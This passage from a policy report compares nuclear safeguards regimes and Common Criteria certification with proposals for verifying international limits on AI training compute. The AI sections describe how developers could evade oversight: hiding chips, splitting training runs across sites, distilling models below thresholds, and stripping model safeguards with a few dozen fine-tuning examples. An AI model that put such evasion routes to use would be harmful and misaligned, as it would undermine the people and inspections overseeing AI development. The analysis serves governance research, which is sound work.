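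Its inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Part of that drop came from the closure of two large plants, but the new approach clearly saved time too. At one German uranium-fuel factory, Thorstensen and Chitumbo report a fall from 450 person-days a year to 65. Still, the two inspectorates had taken about 15 years under the agreement to find an efficient way of working.

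### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals that had both secretly worked on uranium enrichment under military governments. They refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Relations improved after elected governments returned in the 1980s, and the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites.

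In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The following July, in Guadalajara, they signed a treaty giving up nuclear explosives, including supposedly peaceful ones, and setting up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. They kept the right to use nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for submarines. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

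On 13 December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it made the IAEA responsible for full safeguards in both countries and for referring any non-compliance to the Security Council. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes how the IAEA and ABACC inspect plants jointly, with staff from both countries. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

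The ABACC case is the best evidence among the nuclear cases that a regional arrangement can bring reluctant states into a global one. But the return of civilian government may explain both the mutual inspections and the later decision to join the treaty, so it is hard to know how much ABACC contributed.

Cross-inspection was politically easier to accept because Brazil and Argentina inspected each other as equals. Each also had good reason to look carefully, since a neighbour has the most to fear from a secret programme next door. The risk is that two neighbours who value their friendship may overlook each other's minor breaches. Joint inspection with the IAEA makes this harder.

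ABACC did not prevent every conflict with the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from the agency's inspectors, saying it had to protect the design, and the two sides argued for months about how much the inspectors could see.

Argentina and Brazil have not accepted everything the IAEA asks for. Neither had adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol by 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, recognised their four-party agreement as giving equivalent political guarantees, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. This overstates what the agreement does, because accounting for nuclear material does little to uncover activities that a state has not declared. A successful regional inspectorate may therefore give its members an argument for avoiding stricter global rules.

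### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed Latin American governments that other countries' nuclear weapons could endanger them. They opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in Mexico City on 14 February 1967. It prohibits its parties from making, testing, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons and requires each of them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. OPANAL, a regional organisation in Mexico City, oversees the treaty but does not carry out routine inspections.

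The ban depends on outside powers respecting it, so the treaty has two protocols for them. The first commits the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands to keep their territories in the region free of nuclear weapons. The second commits the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to respect the ban and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. Britain ratified the second protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union not until 1979, according to NTI.

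For more than 25 years, the treaty also did not cover Brazil and Argentina, the two countries in the region most capable of breaking it. It would bind a country only once every state in the region and all the relevant outside powers had joined, unless that country waived the condition. Most governments waived it, but Brazil ratified in 1968 without doing so and was not bound until 1994. Argentina did not ratify until 1994.

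OPANAL had to give up some authority before Argentina, Brazil and Chile came in. The treaty originally gave it a role in special inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, its members adopted amendments in August 1992, proposed by those three countries, that made the IAEA the only body allowed to conduct these inspections. In this case, states preferred the global inspectorate to the regional one.

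The treaty's text may have been its most lasting contribution to the global system. Bunn used its safeguards clause as one of his sources when he drafted the inspection article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Latin American negotiators had already found wording that a group of sovereign states would accept, though they could do so only because the IAEA existed to carry out inspections.

### The charge of self-inspection

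In June 1958 Bernard Baruch, who had presented the failed American plan of 1946 to the UN, asked President Eisenhower for reassurance that Euratom would not be inspecting itself. His concern was reasonable, because Euratom's inspectors would be vouching for industries that Euratom was supposed to promote.

The usual reply is that a region's members have different interests. France had no interest in hiding a German bomb, nor Argentina a Brazilian one. In addition, Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, so the government whose plants they visit cannot give them orders. Together, these points are a good answer to the worry that one state will cheat its neighbours.

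Regional inspection provides much weaker assurance if the neighbours might cheat together. During the treaty negotiations, Soviet diplomats objected to American interpretations that would have allowed a united, nuclear-armed Western Europe, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1967). Inspectors employed by such a union could hardly have reassured Moscow. Only an outside inspector could, so it was very important that the IAEA could take its own measurements and reject Euratom's findings.

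### What the regional bodies relied on

None of these regional bodies grew into a global inspectorate. Governments had already founded the IAEA when Euratom's treaty took effect, and it was well established by the time ABACC began. The regional bodies could specialise because the IAEA provided common methods and an outside check.

Both regional inspectorates needed outside powers to agree. American fuel policy gave the Europeans a reason to set up Euratom's safeguards, and the Soviet Union had to accept the formula that preserved them. Nuclear exporters had to decide whether ABACC's arrangements were good enough. The neighbours in each region had similar stakes, since each feared the others' weapons and wanted nuclear power for itself.

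Japan had no regional partner, but it negotiated favourable terms with the IAEA for its national inspectorate, comparable to Euratom's. This suggests that much of Euratom's value to the IAEA came from its competent staff and reliable accounts, which a single country can also provide.

Most regions never built their own nuclear inspectorate. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia have treaties that establish nuclear-weapon-free zones, but they rely on IAEA safeguards. OPANAL still supports efforts to create such zones elsewhere. Middle Eastern states have discussed one since the 1970s but have not agreed on it. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January under an agreement not to attack them, but they do not inspect each other.

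North and South Korea came closest to repeating the South American experiment. In January 1992, weeks after the four-party agreement, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. They set up a joint commission to work out the details, but could not agree on which sites inspectors could visit or how much warning they should give, and no mutual inspection took place. The two Koreas were trying to create trust through inspections, whereas Argentina and Brazil had spent years building it before they let each other's inspectors in.

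## Proposals to inspect AI development as nuclear material is inspected

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leaders, wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority to inspect the largest projects and test whether these met safety standards. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported an agency modelled on the IAEA. By November there was a draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

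An AI model is a file, so inspectors cannot weigh it or measure its radiation as they can with nuclear material. OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking computing power and energy use instead, and most of the detailed proposals since then have taken a similar approach, treating AI chips roughly as the IAEA treats uranium.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The IAEA comes up often, but most works that discuss it as a model also stress its limits, and many conclude that governments should not copy any single institution.

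Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because past failures are instructive too. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Because Soviet spies got through the security around the American bomb project, Ord would not rely on secrecy to give a leading AI developer time for last-minute safety work.

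This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that nuclear-style inspection would work for AI. Hatz also included only works that base recommendations on a nuclear case, so the review probably under-represents people who think the comparison is a mistake.

### Does AI meet the conditions for inspection?

Nuclear inspection depended on a few suppliers, on material that inspectors could measure, and on rival powers that feared the same outcome. AI chips meet the first condition well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,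 2025) lists the main companies: Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes around 90% of the most advanced processors; and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and inspectors can count them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

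Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. They and other critics object mainly that software is easy to copy, that private companies lead the field, and that people disagree about what harm an agreement should prevent.

Copying is a serious problem for inspection. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some models on consumer hardware. A few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Supporters of inspection reply that checks have to happen before training ends, while developers still need many chips. That is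 a good answer for future models, but not for those already in circulation. Gomes, who also wants an IAEA-like body, worries that restricting access to open models would push users towards unmonitored suppliers.

The objection about private companies is weaker. Governments already inspect private industry, and Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. Belfield expects frontier training to become so expensive that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. West Germany and Japan worried about what inspectors might learn from their nuclear plants, and an AI inspector might see code and data that a rival would pay billions for.

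The lack of agreement about harm is the hardest objection to answer. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, and the IAEA can say roughly how much plutonium someone needs to make one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how much compute it takes to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and they respond by proposing a very low limit. Belfield would use compute mainly to decide which models need closer examination. An imprecise threshold is much easier to justify if crossing it leads to a safety test rather than a ban.

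Even the supply of chips may not stay so concentrated. China is building its own chip industry. Ansari cites one assessment that the industry is generations behind in key areas and another that some of its chips are close to recent Western designs. Smugglers also already get around export controls. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year.

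Scher and colleagues judged that the third condition, a shared fear, was missing when they wrote, because neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI.

### How inspectors would check

Of these proposals, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California describes the procedure most fully.

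Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and track it until it reached a declared data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and could not write off a broken one until officials had certified its destruction. Without that check, a country could report working chips as scrap and use them in secret.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would also have to find its existing chips and declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days.

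A developer planning a large training run would report it before starting. The report would include the code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors could examine the data under supervision but could not take any storage devices away.

Once training began, inspectors would need to check whether the chips were doing what the developer had declared. They could measure electricity use and network traffic, since training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. They could also repeat part of the training, using a method Ansari describes. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights along with a record of the data used. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, reruns the training between them and checks whether the result matches the later copy. The developer cannot easily fake the record if it does not know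 which part the inspector will choose.

A match shows that the declared training took place, but the developer might have done something else as well. Inspectors therefore need a balance similar to the one for nuclear material:

Unexplained compute = compute the registered chips performed − compute used for verified work

Inspectors would also look for chips missing from the register. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity data, satellite images, whistleblower reports and inspections of suspicious sites. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

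### The chips behind a threshold

Suppose an agreement requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips needed is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this calculation assumes 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. The developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips, which would cost roughly $1 billion at the 2025 price. A data centre of that size would be very hard to hide.

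A developer willing to take a year could do the same work with fewer chips, about 8,000. That is below the size that Scher and colleagues are confident intelligence agencies could find.

A lower threshold makes banned training much easier to hide. The MIRI draft would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could reach with about 320 chips in 90 days, at a cost of about $10 million. A limit low enough to leave a large safety margin therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

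Small accounting errors could also hide a training run. One thousand chips working at the same rate perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days. If inspectors cannot explain 1% of that work, the missing 10^22 operations are enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would require a developer to report. Large nuclear plants have the same problem, but AI inspectors would have one advantage, since they could order a data centre to switch off chips whose work they could not verify.

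### Why the threshold would not stay useful

Better algorithms are the most predictable problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a developer could match the model in the example with about 11,000 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed sevenfold on its own.

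*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a new model reaches an established level of performance with less compute than earlier ones needed. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to apply only to the few largest models. Lowering the threshold is meant to keep a given capability under control, but will eventually bring many smaller developers under the rules. Raising it keeps regulation manageable but lets capabilities that were once at the frontier spread without oversight. An agreement would have to choose between these approaches, and governments could easily sign the same number in 2027 while expecting it to move in opposite directions.

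Developers could also spread training across several sites. Ansari cites an analysis showing that someone could, in theory, disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8×10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each, much as money launderers split a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to detect this. The sites must exchange results, which slows training. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such project needed to synchronise its sites only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier models.

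Compute used after the main training run also complicates limits on training compute. A model may perform better if it spends longer on each answer, and a training limit does not count that compute. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. A company could also train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The large model would still have to be reported, so this loophole works best where the rules apply only to products on sale or where the company trains the large model in another country.

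Compute is still a useful measure because it is one of the few things about an AI project that an outsider can estimate before the model exists. But an agreement that relied on a fixed compute threshold would lose much of its value within a few years, and would need to replace the threshold with tests of what models can do.

### Which checks exist already

Ansari's 20 hardware mechanisms vary widely in how close they are to use. The most important ones for an international agreement fall into these groups:

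| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Inspections of data centres; cloud companies' billing records; electricity monitoring; analysis of customs data; export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Registers of individual chips; software that checks a chip's location; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters on chips; proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
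| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that several governments must open before training can start |

Some available tools work well only with honest users. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their activity. Electricity monitoring can reveal a big data centre but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

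Location checks are among the more promising mechanisms that need further work. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km from the server. By one estimate, a global system with a few dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The system would show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is being used for.

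A treaty would ideally have a meter on each chip to count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure meter would need protection against an owner who can take the chip apart. Ansari argues that this protection need not be perfect. A government's laboratory could probably defeat the security on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so a meter that reveals tampering may be good enough. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

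Off-switches also raise political objections. One proposal would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed unless its digital licence was regularly renewed. The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Most countries would be reluctant to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable, even if several governments had to agree first.

Ansari expects the most secure mechanisms to take at least six to eight years, including the time for new chips to replace old ones. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, and suppliers would have less power to insist on the new designs. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years to develop secure controls. They hope engineers could then add these controls to existing chips in another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Both timetables are guesses based on little practical work. Ansari's ratings also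 come from one researcher's reading of published studies, and intelligence agencies or chipmakers may be further ahead.

In the meantime, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people visiting data centres, which is slow and expensive but requires no new technology.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes building an international system out of national ones. Countries would first require companies to report frontier training runs and later to get approval for them, as they already do for rocket launches. Governments would also inspect data centres and decide whether a high-risk model was safe enough to release.

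An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and monitor whether countries followed them. Belfield suggests the agency could grow out of the network of government AI institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving on to common safeguards and trial inspections. Regional bodies have a small part in this plan through the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network.

Countries would comply mainly to get access to chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This condition on market access is much like the nuclear suppliers' rule, and it could work well on countries with no other supplier. It would have much less effect on the United States, which controls much of the technology, or on China if it could make its own chips.

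The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to companies or to separate national projects. But the partnership would make agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. China could reasonably see an American-led project, combined with control of the chip supply, as an attempt to lock in an American advantage, which was also the problem with the 1946 plan.

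Belfield's proposal also has less to build on now than when he wrote it. One of the national systems he wanted to use was an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft would stop frontier AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build. Its limits are far stricter than those in existing law:

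- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only at ten times that amount.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

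Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit by mid-2025. The agreement would let people keep using them, and could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. Each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. The head of that staff could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than amending a treaty. The council would also approve surprise inspections, normally by consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own sites unless a more specific rule prevented it. The draft partly compensates for this by letting each country use its own satellites and intelligence services to check on the other.

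Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The draft gives regional bodies no role.

It would also restrict research, because otherwise better algorithms would make the compute limits obsolete. The ban would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites and the design of better AI chips. Algorithm research is harder to monitor than chips, which can be counted, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. But Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would go well beyond nuclear safeguards, since the IAEA's Additional Protocol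 requires states to declare certain research but does not forbid it.

The case for such severe rules depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable and that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe in time. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, could leak secrets and might give governments tools for repression. Anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or expects safety research to keep pace, will find these drawbacks too great. Even someone who shares their estimate of the risk may doubt that two rival governments could maintain the agreement for decades.

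They also offer a staged version that starts with transparency and measures to build trust. Its early steps resemble Belfield's, though the final aims are very different. A chip register would help enforce a ban, a licensing system or ordinary export controls, so governments could start the register before deciding which of these they wanted.

### Judging a country as a whole

Another option is to adapt the IAEA's method of evaluating a state as a whole. Analysts would compare a country's declarations with its chip imports, electricity use, data-centre construction and published research. Suppose a country declared 5,000 chips but customs data suggested it had imported 20,000. The difference would give inspectors a good reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the country was training a forbidden model, since the chips might have gone to another country.

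This would make the system less dependent on any one threshold or device. It would also help countries that lack spy satellites and would otherwise have to trust American or Chinese claims. But much of the evidence about secret sites would still come from those same governments, which might share it selectively. An AI agency would therefore need its own analysts and the right to visit sites. The IAEA had both in Iraq in early 2003, and its findings proved more accurate than the American government's claims.

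## Computer-security testing: how national criteria became the Common Criteria

Countries in a network of AI testing centres would have to decide whether to trust tests carried out by each other's laboratories. This is a more everyday problem than the one nuclear inspectors face, which is to find what a government may be hiding. Governments have dealt with it in computer security since the late 1990s through the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. By August 2025, 36 countries had agreed to accept certificates based on the standard. It is the closest precedent for connected testbeds, and it grew out of national schemes.

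### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s American military agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computer, but no operating system could reliably keep secret files from the wrong users. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build one that could. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the department decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria for commercial manufacturers to meet instead. A centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) issued them in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

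A product could earn one of six classes, from C1 up to A1. Class C2 required individual log-ins, controls over who could open a file, and a record of what users did. Class B1 added labels such as "secret", which the system enforced regardless of what a file's owner wanted.

The government evaluators who examined products often read the criteria differently from the manufacturers. IBM had good reason to expect class C2 for its RACF security software, because an early draft of the criteria had named it as an example of that class. In 1984 the evaluators gave it C1 instead, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. Evaluators and manufacturers later posted more than 2,500 entries in an online forum about what the criteria meant. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the criteria, points out that the people who wrote them shared years of experience and a vocabulary,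 but other people had to apply them.

Lipner's figures add up to only 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Few customers outside the military wanted the stricter classes. C2 evaluations became more common after a 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems.

### Testing the same product twice

The American evaluations were open only to American companies, so other countries set up their own. In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national criteria into a joint European text, ITSEC. Canada published separate criteria in 1993. Each Orange Book class prescribed a fixed set of security features, while ITSEC let a manufacturer state which features its product had, and evaluators then graded how well the evidence supported the claim.

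A company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic therefore had to go through two evaluations. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of a modern evaluation at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $300,000 each, evaluations in three schemes would cost $900,000 for one version of one product. The company would also have to write three sets of documents, and might have to add features that only one government wanted.

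According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria History*, the six governments merged their criteria to spare companies this repetition. The work began in 1993, and that year's *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* list an editorial board of two Americans and one member each from France, Britain, Germany and Canada. The board had to reconcile the Orange Book, ITSEC, the Canadian criteria and a new American draft. This was easier because four European governments had already settled their differences, so the board could start from one European text. Version 1.0 came out in January 1996. After two years of trial evaluations and public comments, the sponsors published a heavily revised version 2.0, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

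Governments signed a separate agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, to accept each other's test results, because the shared criteria did not oblige them to. The version that took effect in May 2000 covered 13 countries.

### From the laboratory to a foreign buyer

The Common Criteria does not contain one list of features that every product must have. It provides a vocabulary for stating security claims and a method for checking them. Three terms matter most:

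- A security target is the manufacturer's statement of which part of the product is under test and what security it provides.
- A protection profile is a set of requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls, so that buyers can compare one firewall with another.
- An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how deeply the evaluators looked. A higher level means more scrutiny, and the product may have no more security features than one at a lower level.

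The United States certified Junos OS 24.2R2, the software on a line of Juniper network switches, on 1 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes how such an evaluation works, drawing on experience in an American laboratory.

The manufacturer writes a security target. The American scheme no longer grades products by assurance level and instead requires the target to match a protection profile, with nothing added or left out. The manufacturer then chooses and pays an accredited private laboratory. An evaluator sets the product up by following the manufacturer's own manual, because customers will have to do the same. The tests are specific. For instance, the evaluator may send the device a deliberately faulty digital certificate and record the network traffic to see whether the device rejects it for the right reason.

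The laboratory sends a confidential technical report to the national certification body, which in the United States is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). NIAP reviews the work, issues the certificate and publishes a summary. A ministry in Japan or India can then buy the switch without having it tested again. Juniper's certificate runs until June 2028.

The ministry is relying on a laboratory it has never visited, supervised by a certification body it does not control, so the participants check one another. A country that wants to issue certificates must undergo a "shadow certification". Under the procedures of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2004), a foreign team studies the country's rules, spends two weeks with its certification body and reviews at least two of its evaluations. All existing participants must then agree to admit the country. The founding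 *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) provides for a new assessment at least every five years, although it describes these assessments as voluntary.

Countries can also join as "certificate-consuming" participants, which accept certificates but do not issue them and need no laboratories. The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page records Ethiopia joining on these terms in 2017, Indonesia in 2019, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus in the summer of 2025. Qatar was promoted to issuing status in March 2023, bringing the number of issuing countries to 18. More countries were due to sign in Rome on 29 September 2026, according to the ICCC programme entry *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*. Issuing countries can also come to lead the system. In 2026 India, an issuing country since 2013, took over the chair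 of the board that develops the standard, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026).

The arrangement has no legal force. A participant may refuse a certificate if it conflicts with the participant's own law, or if the participant is buying the product to protect classified information. If two participants disagree and talks fail, either may stop recognising the certificates in dispute. Any participant can leave by giving written notice.

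Companies take part mainly because governments buy certified products. Since July 2002, American policy has required evaluated products for national security systems, which makes evaluation a condition of market access, though only for one kind of customer. Government purchasing also explains why such a loose arrangement has lasted. A government that ignored foreign certificates would have fewer products to choose from, and its own companies might have to pay for repeat tests abroad.

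### Slow tests and old versions

Evaluations take months and sometimes years. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors, companies spent an average of about six months preparing documents before testing could start. Ten of the 18 American agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the versions on the approved list were out of date.

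Staff were a bottleneck too. In 2005, NIAP lost about ten of the people who reviewed laboratories' work, and each replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. Meanwhile, 142 products were under evaluation and another five to seven arrived each month. A network of AI testing centres would need similar reviewers and would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. A security update creates a new version, so an administrator who installs it may no longer be running the certified product. The manufacturer can ask for a review of only the changes, which is quicker than a new evaluation. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless someone extends them. Janovsky and colleagues found 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones when they collected the records.

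The manufacturer also decides which parts of the product are tested. Patel warns that a product may therefore be certified without anyone having examined its most popular features.

### Do certified products resist attack better?

Some certified products have failed badly. Janovsky and colleagues name three flaws, ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that let attackers recover secret keys from products with high assurance levels. Patel describes an attack on a certified device for entering bank PINs, in which someone cut a small hole in the case and hooked a paperclip onto a wire inside. Lipner concludes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

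A high evaluation level can be misleading. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's Windows earned EAL4, then the highest level that all participants recognised. But Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the security target assumed a well-managed network with no hostile users. Most Windows computers were on the internet, so their owners could learn very little from the certificate.

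Some evidence supports the scheme. Officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws and that companies made two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven manufacturers that GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed products. Janovsky and colleagues found that certain certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, though companies that choose to meet those requirements may be more careful in general. Shapiro himself said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not worth what it cost.

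Nobody has settled the question, partly because the laboratories' findings are secret. NIAP had no figures on the flaws its laboratories found because of confidentiality agreements with the manufacturers. A manufacturer can also withdraw a faulty feature from the evaluation rather than repair it. Because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, a laboratory known for strictness may lose business. The national bodies are supposed to keep this pressure from weakening evaluations, but they mostly see what the laboratory has written down.

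The tests probably catch mistakes, but a certificate is a poor guide to how well a product will resist a skilled attacker. Anyone copying the scheme for an AI agreement would have to collect results from the beginning to find out whether the tests worked.

### Narrower recognition worldwide, deeper recognition in Europe

The 2000 arrangement covered levels EAL1 to EAL4, but the participants narrowed it in 2014. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page, they now recognise results up to EAL4 only if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile", developed by an international group of experts for that type of product. They recognise other certificates only up to EAL2. A product that earned a higher level keeps its certificate, but other participants treat it as EAL2.

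Lipner reports that the participants moved towards narrow requirements with specified tests because they had concluded that the extensive design documents brought no benefit. In early 2014 the American scheme also announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Narrow tests also make mutual recognition easier. The 2000 text acknowledges that many evaluations call for expert judgement, which a foreign government can check much less easily than a specified test.

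European governments kept a deeper agreement among themselves, SOG-IS (2010), which recognised the highest levels for smart cards and similar hardware, where European companies and laboratories were strong. The EU has since built a voluntary certification scheme on it, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The scheme has a "substantial" and a "high" level, which depend on how determined an attacker the evaluators imitate.

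As a result, countries can recognise the same certificate at different levels. In May 2026 France certified software for a digital-signature card at EAL5 with additions. EU countries can rely on that result in full, but a buyer in Japan would count it as EAL2 unless the evaluation followed a collaborative profile. This difference is reasonable if European governments know one another's laboratories better, but it also makes the global arrangement least useful for products that need high assurance.

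Some countries have reduced their role. The United Kingdom, one of the six founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British companies and customers had little interest in certificates. New Zealand had shared a certification body with Australia, and this arrangement was the closest the system had to a regional hub outside Europe. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021 because it was doing too little of the work to justify keeping the role.

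China and Russia never joined, although both have adopted versions of the standard for their own national schemes. They could copy the text without trusting American laboratories or letting foreign teams review their own. In August 2025 there were no participants from Latin America, and Ethiopia was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. The Common Criteria shows that national and regional schemes can grow into something much larger, but not that they can bring in rivals, since the founders were all members of NATO and already shared far more sensitive secrets.

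### Which parts would work for AI?

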